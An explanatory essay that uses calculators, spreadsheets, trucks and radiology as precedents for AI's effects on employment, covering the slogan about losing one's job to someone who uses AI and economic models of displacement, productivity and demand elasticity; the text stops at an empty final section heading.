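# Calculators, Spreadsheets and Trucks as Precedents for AI: What Earlier Tools Show About Work and Productivity

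## The three precedents and what they are used to argue

People often cite calculators, electronic spreadsheets and motor trucks when they argue about what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to jobs. These tools are useful precedents because they took over a great deal of work that people or animals used to do, and enough time has passed to see what happened to the workers.

People draw opposite conclusions from these precedents. The linguist Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*, quotes Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Altman has called ChatGPT "a calculator for words" and compared worries about it to the old worry that calculators would end mathematics teaching. The truck precedent is less reassuring, because a haulage firm that kept its horses risked losing business to rivals that bought trucks.

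### The three tools

Before office machines, clerks added columns of figures by hand, and people used a slide rule or a book of printed logarithms for harder calculations. The Henry Ford museum's *Burroughs Class I / Model 9 Adding Machine, 1910* dates the adding machine to 1886, when the American Arithmometer Company perfected William Burroughs's design. According to Wootton, in *The Comptometer and the Burroughs*, such machines became essential in most American business offices between 1885 and 1915 and hastened the separation of accounting from bookkeeping. The pocket calculator came much later and spread much faster. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments designed a hand-held model in 1967. The Computer History Museum's *From Desktops to Handhelds* gives the price of the first mass-market one, the Bowmar Brain, as $245 in 1971, and by the mid-1970s cheap models cost less than $10. Schoolchildren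 soon had them, and some adults feared that skill in mental arithmetic would disappear, according to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford's *Pocket Calculator*. The Smithsonian curator Kidwell writes in *Mathematical Treasure* that electronic calculators had displaced both slide rules and adding machines by 1988. Bowmar was bankrupt by 1975, though it had perhaps been the largest calculator maker in 1973.

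A spreadsheet was originally a large sheet of ledger paper with rows and columns. A row might hold one kind of expense and a column one month, with totals at the edges. Changing one monthly expense meant working out everything again, a chore that managers left to accountants, junior analysts and secretaries (Levy, 1984, *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*). Mainframe programs had handled such calculations since the 1960s, but *A History of Microcomputer Spreadsheets* (Power, 2000) describes them as difficult and time-consuming to use. In 1978 Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, had the idea of putting the ledger on a small computer. He and a programmer friend, Bob Frankston, wrote VisiCalc, which went on sale on 17 October 1979, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*. The user typed formulas into the cells, and when one number changed,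 the program recalculated every figure that depended on it. By 1981 VisiCalc was selling about 30,000 copies a month. Its successor, Lotus 1-2-3, appeared in January 1983 and Microsoft's Excel in 1985. Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati, told Levy that a job of twenty hours now took 15 minutes. That is 80 times faster, but it is one satisfied user's estimate for one kind of job.

Of the three tools, the truck took longest to spread. At the start of the twentieth century, goods in the United States went long distances by rail and short ones by horse-drawn wagon, as Scientific American's *The Motor Vehicle, 1917* describes. The Winton company built the first American truck, a gasoline-powered delivery wagon, in 1898. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Registrations, by States, 1900* (1997) lists 700 trucks in 1904 and 10,123 in 1910, when the country had about 45 cars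 for every truck. The count passed 1.1 million in 1920 and 3.6 million in 1930, and was 4.7 million in 1939. According to Invention & Technology's *The Dawn Of The Truck*, the start was slow because buyers could not predict running costs, firms had money tied up in horses and stables, and banks would not lend for a truck without other collateral. Trucks proved useful in the First World War, and road-building in the 1920s made them faster and cheaper to run. By the 1930s horse-drawn wagons were becoming rare in big cities.

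### Tasks, occupations and machines

Labour economists distinguish tasks from occupations. A **task** is one piece of work, such as adding a column of figures. An **occupation** is a kind of job counted in labour statistics, such as bookkeeper, and is made up of tasks. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a plumber, who fixes pipes but also diagnoses problems, estimates costs, orders supplies and schedules appointments. A machine that takes over one of these tasks leaves the others, so an occupation can lose a task without disappearing.

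A **substitute** is a machine that does a worker's task in the worker's place. A **complement** is a machine that raises the value of what the worker still does. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) retells how British weavers experienced both. The spinning jenny of the 1760s was a complement to weavers. It made yarn cheaper, which made cloth cheaper, so people bought more cloth. Someone still had to weave it, and weavers' wages rose. Later the power loom, a substitute, did the weaving itself and wrecked the weavers' living. The same machine can be a complement to one worker and a substitute for another, as the jenny was for people who spun yarn by hand.

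**Adoption** is when a person or firm starts using a tool regularly, which can be well after they buy it. Levy reports that Allen Sneider, a partner in the Boston office of an accounting firm, bought an Apple computer in 1978 but could not make it useful in the business until he got an early copy of VisiCalc.

### Argument by analogy

Someone who reasons from the calculator to AI is making an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: a known case resembles a new case in certain respects; the known case has some further feature; so the new case has that feature too, or one like it. Altman's comparison, extended to work, comes out like this:

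1. Calculators did mental work faster and more cheaply than people, and so does AI.
2. Mathematicians kept their work after the calculator arrived.
3. So mathematicians will keep their work after AI arrives.

The first two lines do not prove the conclusion, so the question is how strongly they support it. The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, so the analogy can hold even though a chatbot looks nothing like a truck. Counting resemblances does not help much either, since many of them may have nothing to do with the conclusion.

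Two philosophers whose work the encyclopedia discusses offer a better test. Mary Hesse held that an analogy fails if the new case lacks an essential property of the old one. Physicists, for instance, had modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. A fluid is conserved as it flows, and Hesse thought the analogy was no longer acceptable once physicists found that heat is not. On Paul Bartha's later account, which properties are essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. One first explains why the known case turned out as it did, then checks whether the new case lacks anything the explanation relies on. If it does, the difference is critical, however many similarities remain.

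Mathematics probably survived the calculator because the calculator did only the arithmetic. A person still had to choose the problem, set it up and decide what the answer meant. The essay *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) observes more broadly that earlier technologies mostly affected secondary parts of a profession, such as the communication of results, and left the creation of results to people. AI systems now write proofs themselves, so they are not limited in the way the calculator was, and line 3 loses most of the support that line 2 gave it. This does not show that mathematicians will lose their work, a question that has to be answered with other evidence.

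A difference between AI and an earlier tool weakens the argument only if it bears on the conclusion. Rodriguez Louro lists five ways generative AI differs from a calculator: it makes things up and can persuade; it raises ethical problems, such as the treatment of the low-paid workers who label its data; it can undermine people's autonomy; it reproduces social and linguistic bias; and it is an "everything machine" with no narrow domain. All five matter to a school or regulator deciding how to treat AI. For a forecast about jobs, linguistic bias matters little and breadth matters most, because a machine with no narrow domain can be used for more of the tasks in an occupation. Unreliability also matters, but in the other direction, because people have to check the output.

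Older tools also did things that only humans could do before, although people often cite this as what sets AI apart. Autor and Thompson point out that chainsaws, pocket calculators and airplanes all surpass people at the tasks they were designed for. Even arithmetic once ranked as high mental labour. The nineteenth-century mathematician Frederick Barnard regarded it as "toil of pure intelligence", according to a talk abstract from the University of Pennsylvania. Autor and Thompson do consider AI new in its ability to learn from examples, since earlier machines could only follow procedures that someone had spelled out in advance.

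### Five questions in one

The phrase "what happened when the spreadsheet came in" covers at least five separate questions:

1. Will the tool spread?
2. Will a worker who refuses it lose out?
3. Will the occupation shrink?
4. Will pay in the occupation fall?
5. Will total employment fall?

Whether a tool spread is the easiest question to settle afterwards, using sales or registration figures. All three tools spread, but at very different speeds. The pocket calculator went from an expensive novelty to a cheap, everyday item in about five years, while the truck took about three decades to become common.

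What happens to those who refuse a new tool depends on the job and the date. In 1914 several New York dairies found trucks inferior for home milk delivery, because a trained horse walked from door to door while the driver carried the bottles, whereas a truck would have needed a second employee. A telephone company at one point ran five times as many horse-drawn wagons as trucks, because its vehicles stood idle for much of the day and an idle truck cost too much. These firms did not suffer for keeping their horses, which were the right choice for that work at that time.

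The spreadsheet can be used as a gloomy or a cheerful precedent for AI, depending partly on which occupation we look at. In the popular version of the story, broadcast by Alabama Public Radio (2015), the software replaced many bookkeepers and accounting clerks, while the number of accountants in the same offices grew over the same years because clients began asking them to compare business plans.

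Pay and employment in an occupation can move in opposite directions, as they did for two groups of American clerks. In 1980 accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers handle well, and computers then spread through both occupations. Autor and Thompson found that employment of accounting clerks fell by 32 per cent while their wages rose by 39 per cent. Employment of inventory clerks grew by 175 per cent while their wages fell by 13 per cent. MIT Sloan gives the period of the comparison as 1980 to 2018.

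Autor and Thompson argue that software automated the accounting clerks' simple tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the hard ones, which fewer people could do. Handheld scanners and stock systems automated the inventory clerks' harder tasks, leaving counting and stocking, which many more people could do. Software probably doesn't fully explain what happened to the inventory clerks, since the growth of online retailers such as Amazon also created great demand for warehouse labour.

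None of this determines total employment, because people who leave one occupation may find work in another. As computers spread through clerks' offices between 1978 and 1998, American payrolls grew by about 37 million jobs, according to census figures compiled in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026).

### Two opposite lessons

The optimistic lesson is that people adapted, so there is no need to worry. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Schlott (2026) calls history a helpful guide and promises in the full title that "Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". The historical record supports this lesson for total employment over the long run. Kishtainy observes that two centuries of new technology have not produced ever-rising unemployment; if they had, only a small and shrinking share of people would now be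 working.

It is a much worse answer for particular workers. After the power loom, Friedrich Engels found hand-loom weavers in Manchester working 18 hours a day on collapsing wages. The economic historian Robert Allen's figures show that real wages in Britain stagnated for decades while output per worker rose, and caught up only after the middle of the nineteenth century. The people who adapt are often not the people who lost the work. Autor and Thompson note that factory workers displaced by automation rarely became computer programmers. Esposito and Zhang, who are fairly hopeful about new jobs, write that employment moved "often painfully".

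The other lesson drawn from these precedents is that people who refused the new tools were ruined, so everyone should adopt AI now. Similar stories date back to the first spreadsheets. Theodore Stein of the Connecticut Mutual insurance company told Levy about a chief financial officer there who wanted figures that the company's experts struggled to provide. The officer took an Apple and a copy of VisiCalc home for the weekend, and on Monday showed the experts how to get the figures. The following week they all came to learn the program. Today's version is the slogan that you will lose your job to a person who uses AI, not to AI itself.

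This lesson is about workers who refuse a new tool, and it assumes that the occupation will still exist for those who adopt it. In 1984 an insurance analyst could keep up by using a $3,000 computer and a $500 program, without knowing how to program. A hand-loom weaver had no such option, because the power loom did the weaving. Even where everyone can adopt the tool, showing that refusal ruins people requires comparing adopters with similar people who did not adopt it. Stein's office anecdote cannot do that, and in it the experts are embarrassed but nobody loses a job.

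## "Use the tool or be replaced by someone who does"

The best-known recent speaker of this slogan is probably Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run much of the world's AI. In May 2025 he spoke on stage with the financier Michael Milken, in a conversation that appears in the Milken Institute's *A New Innovation Economy*. Milken said he had a substantial advantage in the 1960s because he could work out yields (the return on an investment) in his head. When the calculator came out in 1970, he said, he "got disintermediated". Huang joked that Milken had done pretty well since. Milken added that he used to remember millions of trades, until computers began to store them, and he asked what AI would do to work.

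Huang answered that AI would affect every job, and that some jobs would disappear and new ones would be created. He said people would lose their jobs to "somebody who uses AI" rather than to an AI, and urged everybody to start using it.

Milken's story doesn't really fit this pattern. He had a scarce skill, and the calculator gave it to everyone else. He lost an advantage but kept his career, and nobody with a calculator replaced him. A tool that makes a rare skill common threatens the people who have that skill, whether or not they adopt the tool.

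Huang's description of AI a few minutes earlier is hard to reconcile with the slogan. He said older information technology was a tool that a person had to sit at a computer and use. AI "has the ability to automate", he said, and he compared it to a digital robot in a data centre that does work for you. If AI can work without a user, a firm may be able to replace a worker with AI itself rather than with someone who uses it.

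Huang repeated the slogan at Stanford's business school in April 2026. Angelo (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won't lose your job to AI*, quotes him as saying it is likely that "most people will lose their job to somebody who uses AI". He probably did not mean literally that a minority of workers will end up doing the work of the majority, because he also expects AI to help fill a worldwide shortage of workers. He concluded that "we have to make sure that everybody uses AI".

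### Older versions

The saying is older than today's AI. In February 2015, the World Economic Forum's *Will technology replace teachers?* included a version in which teachers who use technology replace those who don't. Its author, Michael Trucano, was an education specialist at the World Bank, and the World Bank's *Will technology replace teachers?* gives his argument at greater length. In the late 1990s, Trucano was training teachers in Ghana to use the internet when he met a man who said he was over 70. The man was delighted to find all of Shakespeare's plays online, but he was glad not to be a young teacher because he feared that computers would eventually replace them. Trucano argued that technology takes over some of a teacher's tasks and adds harder ones, and that the teacher usually becomes more important. He based this on work in dozens of countries, but he gave no count of teachers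 who had lost their jobs to colleagues with computers.

Language teachers had the saying too. Transparent Language, a firm that sells language-learning software, credits a version to Ray Clifford, for many years the chancellor of the Defense Language Institute, where the US military teaches languages. A milder version, on a slide for language teachers at Kenyon College, is that teachers with a sound knowledge of computers will "do better" than those without it, with no mention of replacement. Neither version has a firm date, so the origin of the saying is not established.

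By 2017 radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, were saying this about AI. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that a radiologist was like the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, replied at a conference in Chicago on 27 November 2017. According to Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017* (2017), he compared AI to an aircraft's autopilot, which does the monotonous part of flying while most passengers still want a pilot on board. He said AI would not replace radiologists, but "radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't". Langlotz's editorial *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (2019) ends with the same sentence.

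Langlotz also disclosed in the editorial that he had consulting fees or stock options from several AI firms, and Huang's company sells AI hardware. Their financial interests are a reason to check the argument, but do not make it wrong.

### What has to be true

The slogan is a warning and a piece of advice in one. The warning is that people who refuse the tool will lose their jobs. The advice is to learn the tool and be safe. Together they need five premises:

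1. The tool raises the output of a worker who uses it.
2. Rivals will adopt it.
3. Buyers will not purchase enough extra output to keep everyone employed.
4. The job survives once everyone in it uses the tool.
5. Skill with the tool is scarce enough to protect those who learn it.

The warning about being replaced depends mainly on the first three, and the advice to use the tool depends mainly on the last two, so the warning can be right even if the advice is bad.

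Suppose, for example, that ten bookkeepers each keep the accounts of ten clients, and a new program lets a bookkeeper handle twenty. Suppose also that the total stays at 100 clients, and that they go first to the bookkeepers who have the program, because those bookkeepers are quicker.

| Bookkeepers with the program | Clients they can serve | Clients left for the others | Bookkeepers with work |
|---|---|---|---|
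| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 9 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 7 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 200 | 0 | 5 |

When one bookkeeper adopts the program, she doubles her clients, and the other nine are left with enough work for eight. One of them loses a job to someone who uses the tool, as Huang said. With five adopters, all five refusers are out of work, so the slogan is right up to this point.

If all ten bookkeepers adopt the tool, they can serve 200 clients, but there are only 100, so five of them are still surplus. None has an advantage from using the tool, so who stays depends on something else, such as price, reputation or luck. Adopting the tool could have saved any one of them, but keeping all ten busy would take 200 clients. Whether cheaper bookkeeping attracts that many depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent.

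Pay works in a similar way. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) models workers who can pay to learn a new technology. Skilled workers keep learning it until the price of their service has fallen so far that the extra earnings only just cover the cost of learning. Suppose a bookkeeper has ten clients who each pay $100 a week, and a program that would let her serve twenty costs $50 a week to learn and run. Once the fee falls to $52.50, a bookkeeper who uses the program to serve twenty clients takes in $1,050 and keeps $1,000, the same as before the program existed. A bookkeeper who refused it and still serves ten clients earns $525.

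In this model, early users gain for a while, later users gain nothing, and those who refuse lose nearly half their income. Workers can feel strong pressure to adopt a tool even when it leaves none of them better off in the end. The lasting gain goes to the clients, who pay about half as much.

### Does the tool help, and do rivals take it up?

The accountant who did 20 hours' work in 15 minutes on an early spreadsheet had no doubt that the tool raised output. But Trucano writes that technology often increases a teacher's administrative work in the short run. At a school he visited in Russia, teachers had to enter test scores both on paper and on a computer for many months, until the new system worked properly.

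In the 1990s developers produced software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, which are X-rays that screen for breast cancer. It did well in trials, and from 2001 Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, paid radiologists $7 extra for each mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74 per cent of mammograms, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics, covering 1998 to 2002, found that doctors at the seven clinics with the software did 20 per cent more biopsies and detected no more cancers. Medicare dropped the extra payment in 2018. Radiologists who refused the software lost some fees, but their patients were probably no worse off. Rivals may adopt a tool because someone pays them to, so wide use does not prove that it works.

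Even useful tools rarely reach everyone at once. In 1997, long after the spreadsheet was introduced, 77 per cent of American workers were in occupations that Bessen counts as mixed, meaning that between 10 and 90 per cent of their workers used computers. Studies of older technologies found old and new methods in use side by side for as long as several decades.

Bessen's model gives one reason. An established worker has already paid for training in the old method, and may do better to keep using it at a lower wage than to pay for new training or change occupations. The same wage may be too low to attract newcomers, who would have to pay for the training first. In that case the old method dies out as its users retire, without anyone having to lose a job to a computer user. The slogan is difficult to refute because it has no time limit, so someone who refuses the tool and still has a job might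 still be replaced later.

### Typists and word processors

Adopting the tool protects a worker only if the job survives. Sangeet Paul Choudary, a writer on business strategy, criticizes the slogan on this point. In *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job, but someone using AI will'*, he calls it "true, but utterly useless" because it does not specify which jobs it covers, what kind of AI it refers to, or what the person using AI will do differently.

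His main example is the typist. Typists competed on speed, accuracy and layout, and their skill was valuable because a mistake could mean retyping a whole document. He writes that when word processors arrived, typists believed a version of today's slogan and assumed they would be safe if they learned the new machine. But word processors made corrections easy, and typing became something everyone in the office did as part of other work. Typists lost their jobs because few firms still needed someone to type full-time, not because better typists replaced them.

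The slogan was literally true for typists, who lost their jobs to people who used word processors. But those people were managers and other office staff who now typed their own letters, so a typist who mastered the program would still have had no job in which to use it. The case shows how learning a tool can fail to protect a worker, but Choudary gives no figures for typists' employment or for what happened to those who retrained, so it is unclear how often this happens.

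He has two further objections, which apply even if the job survives. The first is that when a tool is cheap and everyone has it, high output becomes ordinary, and the profit goes to whoever controls something that is still scarce, as a landowner profits when farming becomes more productive. He writes that session musicians have had more work than ever since music streaming began, but at rates that no longer justify the effort. The second is that a tool can change the wider system around a job. The shipping container changed which ports were worth using, so Liverpool lost importance and Singapore gained it, and a Liverpool docker could not change that by learning to work a crane.

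The typists' fate was unusual. Bessen compared the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census with those of 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation. Many others vanished because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a new technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Machines usually took over only some of an occupation's tasks, so most occupations survived automation in that period, when no machine could do most office work unaided. Bessen allows that future AI might automate whole jobs, though in 2016 he thought this unlikely in more than a few occupations in the near future.

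### The evidence for the slogan

Bessen's main results are the best evidence for the slogan. He followed 317 American occupations from 1980 to 2013, using census data on employment and surveys that asked people whether they used a computer at work. At the average level of computer use, an occupation's employment grew about 1.7 per cent a year faster than it would have without computers, which adds up to about 18 per cent over ten years. He found the same pattern in occupations with many routine tasks, the ones people often expect computers to destroy.

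Much of this growth came at the expense of other workers. An occupation grew more slowly when other people in its industry used computers more. Bessen combined the two effects and found a net gain of only about 0.45 per cent a year, so losses elsewhere cancelled roughly three quarters of the initial growth. Well-paid jobs grew and low-paid jobs shrank.

Before desktop publishing software arrived in the 1980s, a designer drew a page and sent it to a typesetter, who made it up for printing and sent it back for corrections, sometimes more than once. The software let designers make up the page themselves and change it as they went. The number of typesetters fell, and the number of graphic designers grew. In the same way, there are now fewer telephone operators and more receptionists.

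This is strong evidence that people who use computers take work from people who do not. But Bessen measured occupations, and the slogan is advice to individuals. Typesetters who bought the software were still typesetters, and the work was moving to designers. Better advice would have been to become a designer, which requires more than learning a program. The results are also associations. Computers were more common in well-paid occupations with many graduates, and some of those occupations might have grown anyway, although Bessen allowed for other influences on growth.

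### Is skill with the tool worth anything?

If skill with a tool is scarce, employers should pay more for it. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993), the economist Alan Krueger used American survey data from the 1980s and found that people who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15 per cent more than otherwise similar people who did not. This seemed to show that learning to use a computer raised a worker's pay.

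John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke tested that reading in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1997), using three large surveys of German workers. The German wage premium for using a computer was very close to the American one. But they also found that workers who used calculators, telephones, and pens or pencils earned large premiums, and that people who sat down at work earned more too.

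Nobody thinks that a worker can get a raise by picking up a pencil, since almost everyone can use one. More likely, pencil users earn more because well-paid jobs tend to be desk jobs, which involve pencils. The computer premium could have arisen in the same way, if employers gave computers to people who would have earned more anyway. Computer skill may still have been valuable, but we can't measure its value by simply comparing users with non-users.

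Bessen has better evidence that the skill was scarce, at least for a time. Pay within the same occupation was more unequal where computer use was higher, and he argues that this happened because the new skills were costly and only some workers acquired them. He estimates that computer use accounts for 45 per cent of the growth since 1990 in the pay gap between workers near the top and those in the middle.

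Knowing how to use AI probably won't be scarce in the same way. Huang told Milken's audience that only a handful of them could write programs in C++, but that all of them could program an AI because they could talk to it. He called AI "one of the easiest to use technologies in history". If he is right, basic skill with AI will give workers little protection, and anything that does protect them will have to be harder to acquire. Nvidia does say that it wants "expert AI users" in marketing, finance and engineering, but an expert user in finance presumably has to know finance as well, and that knowledge may be scarcer than skill with AI.

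### Radiologists since 2016

Radiologists are a good test because people made definite forecasts about them. Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most, and advised hospitals to stop training them. Langlotz expected radiologists who used AI to replace those who didn't.

The United States has about 10 per cent more radiologists than it did when Hinton spoke ten years ago. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that their average pay rose 9 per cent in a year to $571,000 in 2025. There were 7,469 advertised vacancies in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Hinton has since said he was speaking only of image analysis.

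Langlotz was right that radiologists would stay. He also forecast that those who use AI would replace those who don't, but there is little sign of that so far. By one estimate, 48 per cent of radiologists used AI at all in 2024. Nobody seems to have compared the careers of users and non-users directly, but the profession has too few people to fill its posts, so hospitals have little reason to dismiss a radiologist for reading scans without AI.

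The main reason is that hospitals and patients wanted far more scans, so the premise that buyers will not purchase enough extra output was false. It had also been false in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans, yet no radiologist lost a job. Results came back faster, doctors ordered more scans, and the number of scans per insured American patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. An ageing population has added to demand since then.

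Two other things protected radiologists' jobs. Reading scans is only part of the work. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images, though the share would be higher for those who do no teaching or hands-on procedures. In addition, American public insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Few occupations have that kind of legal protection, and bookkeepers and graphic designers do not.

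The AI in this test was also narrow. Most radiology programs look for a single condition in a single type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work. Their record is weak evidence of how a system that could read any scan and write the report would perform.

### Employers who insist

Since 2025 some employers have pushed their staff to use AI instead of leaving that pressure to competition. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, head of the online-shopping company Shopify, told staff in a memo he also made public that he now expected everyone to use AI. That August Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who had not started using the company's AI coding tools by a deadline and had no good reason. In March 2026 Huang announced that Nvidia's engineers would get an allowance of AI use worth nearly half their salary.

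In a survey that Angelo reports, 60 per cent of executives said they were considering cutting employees who refuse to adopt AI. Workers who used AI were three times as likely as slow adopters to have had both a promotion and a pay rise in the previous year. The survey comes from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, and executives who consider dismissals may not carry them out. The promotion figure has the same weakness as the pencil premium, since ambitious people may be quicker both to try a new tool and to win promotion.

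Still, a worker who refuses to use the tool after a manager has set a deadline risks being replaced, even if the tool does not improve productivity. In the same survey, 29 per cent of workers admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, and about a third of those gave fear of AI as a reason.

Lütke's memo had a second rule, which fits the slogan less well. A team that wanted to hire first had to show that AI could not do the work. If it could not show this, the post went unfilled. The applicant who would have been hired lost the job to AI, or to AI and the existing team, and skill with AI would not have helped.

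## How a labour-saving tool can raise or lower employment

A labour-saving tool lets a firm produce the same amount with fewer workers. Employment can still rise if the firm sells much more. Radiologists kept their jobs after hospitals went digital because doctors ordered many more scans. The effect on employment depends on which tasks the tool takes over, how far the price falls and how strongly buyers respond.

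### The task model

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a model that many studies of automation now use. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they treat production as a range of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, as well as accounting, transport and sales. People or capital, meaning machines and software, can do each task.

In the model, tasks lie along a line, with those that suit people best at the far end. Machines do every task up to a certain point and people do the rest. Automation moves that point toward the far end, so machines do more tasks and people do fewer. Inventions can also add tasks at the far end.

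Acemoglu and Restrepo measure demand for labour by the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers:

wage bill = value added × labour's share

Value added is what a firm's output sells for, minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. When a machine takes over a task, labour's share of value added falls. This is the **displacement effect**. The machine also makes production cheaper, so the firm produces and sells more and needs more work on the tasks people still do. This is the **productivity effect**.

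Suppose a shirt company adds $100 of value a day and its workers do 60 per cent of the tasks. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of value added equals its share of the tasks, so total wages are $60. A new machine then reduces the workers' share of the tasks to 50 per cent. If value added stayed at $100, wages would fall to $50. If it rose to $110, wages would still fall, to $55. Value added would have to rise by 20 per cent, to $120, to keep wages at $60.

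A higher wage bill can mean more jobs, better pay or both. The model does not determine the balance between them, which depends partly on how readily people take up the work.

A mediocre machine can be worse for workers than a brilliant one, because it replaces them but saves too little money to create much work elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which replaced human staff but is widely considered poor. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in *Rebalancing AI*, add the self-checkout till, where customers do the scanning that cashiers used to do. A machine saves more where labour is scarce and expensive, and Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may be why automation has done less harm to workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States.

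Sometimes the displacement effect is larger, and employment falls. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for the United States that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent.

Some improvements to a tool displace nobody. If a firm has already automated its weaving, replacing an old loom with a faster one makes its cloth cheaper without taking any more tasks from its workers.

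### New tasks

Automation alone would by now have left people with a small and shrinking part of production. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that **new tasks**, work that did not exist before and that people are hired to do, have prevented this. Nineteenth-century industry needed machinists, repairmen and railway conductors. Computers created work in programming, database design and security. About half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

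Between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of value added in American agriculture fell from 33 to 17 per cent as horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread. Farming was then a third of the economy, yet overall demand for labour rose. Production shifted towards industry, which used much more labour, and labour's share within industry rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent in 1890 as new factory and clerical jobs appeared.

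Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the size of each effect in the United States since the Second World War. The figures below are yearly contributions to the growth of the wage bill per capita. Two smaller effects they measured account for the difference between the sum of these figures and the total.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
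| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Growth of the wage bill per head | 2.5% | 1.33% |

New tasks offset almost all of the displacement in the first period but only half of it in the second, when productivity also grew more slowly.

Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred changes in tasks from labour's share in each industry, without observing the tasks directly. They counted any fall in the share beyond what wages and the cost of capital could explain as automation, and any such rise as new tasks. Because the method assumes competitive markets, it would also count a fall as automation if it came from firms gaining the power to charge more or pay less.

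### When employment rises

The model describes a whole economy. A simpler rule for one industry uses the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to a price cut.

Employment equals the number of units sold multiplied by the labour needed for each unit. Suppose a tool halves the labour per unit. If labour is the only cost and the firm passes on the whole saving, the price halves too. With an elasticity of 1, sales double. With an elasticity of e, they grow by a factor of 2 to the power e. Each unit needs half as much labour, so employment changes by a factor of

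2^e × ½ = 2^(e − 1)

The factor of ½ is the displacement effect, and 2^e is the productivity effect. Employment rises if the elasticity e is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

Few products cost nothing but labour. If labour is 60 per cent of the cost, halving it cuts the price only to 0.7 of what it was, because the other 40 per cent has not changed. To keep everyone employed, sales must still double, but now they have to double in response to a 30 per cent price cut. That takes an elasticity of about 1.94, which is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 1/0.7. For an industry that starts with 100 workers, the results are:

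| Elasticity | Workers afterwards, if labour is the whole cost | Workers afterwards, if labour is 60 per cent of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 | 71 |
| 1.5 | 141 | 85 |
| 2 | 200 | 102 |

With the same tool, the same customers and an elasticity of 1.5, employment therefore rises by 41 per cent in one industry and falls by 15 per cent in another.

When labour is only part of the cost, demand must be more elastic to maintain employment as a tool removes more of the labour. In the second industry, a tool that removes 90 per cent of the labour lowers the price to 0.46. Sales would have to grow tenfold to keep everyone in work, which requires an elasticity of nearly 3. If the tool removes all the labour, no elasticity is high enough to maintain employment.

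Bessen (2019) shows in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that when output per worker rises by 1 per cent, the percentage change in employment is about the price elasticity of demand minus 1. He assumes that labour is the only cost and that competition keeps the price equal to it.

These calculations assume that the tool costs nothing and that customers get the whole saving. Both assumptions lower the break-even elasticity, which makes a rise in employment look more likely. The bookkeeping program in the earlier example cost $2.50 per client, which raises the break-even elasticity only from 1 to 1.08. But suppose that in the industry where labour is 60 per cent of cost, the tool adds a tenth of the old price to the cost of each unit. The price then falls only to 0.8 of its old level, and the break-even elasticity is 3.1. If the tool is free but the firm keeps half of the saving as profit,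 the price falls to 0.85 and the break-even elasticity is 4.3.

The sums leave out the possibility that people will buy more of a product, even at the old price, because a tool has made it better or quicker to deliver. This is part of what happened in radiology, where results came back sooner.

The rule also applies only to the industry that adopts the tool. When a product gets cheaper and people don't buy much more of it, they have money left to spend on other things. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, points out that farming's share of American employment fell from 41 per cent in 1900 to 2 per cent in 2000, with no long-run rise in unemployment. As cars replaced horses in the 1920s, blacksmiths and stable hands lost work, while roadside motels and fast-food restaurants opened to serve motorists.

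### Why demand weakens

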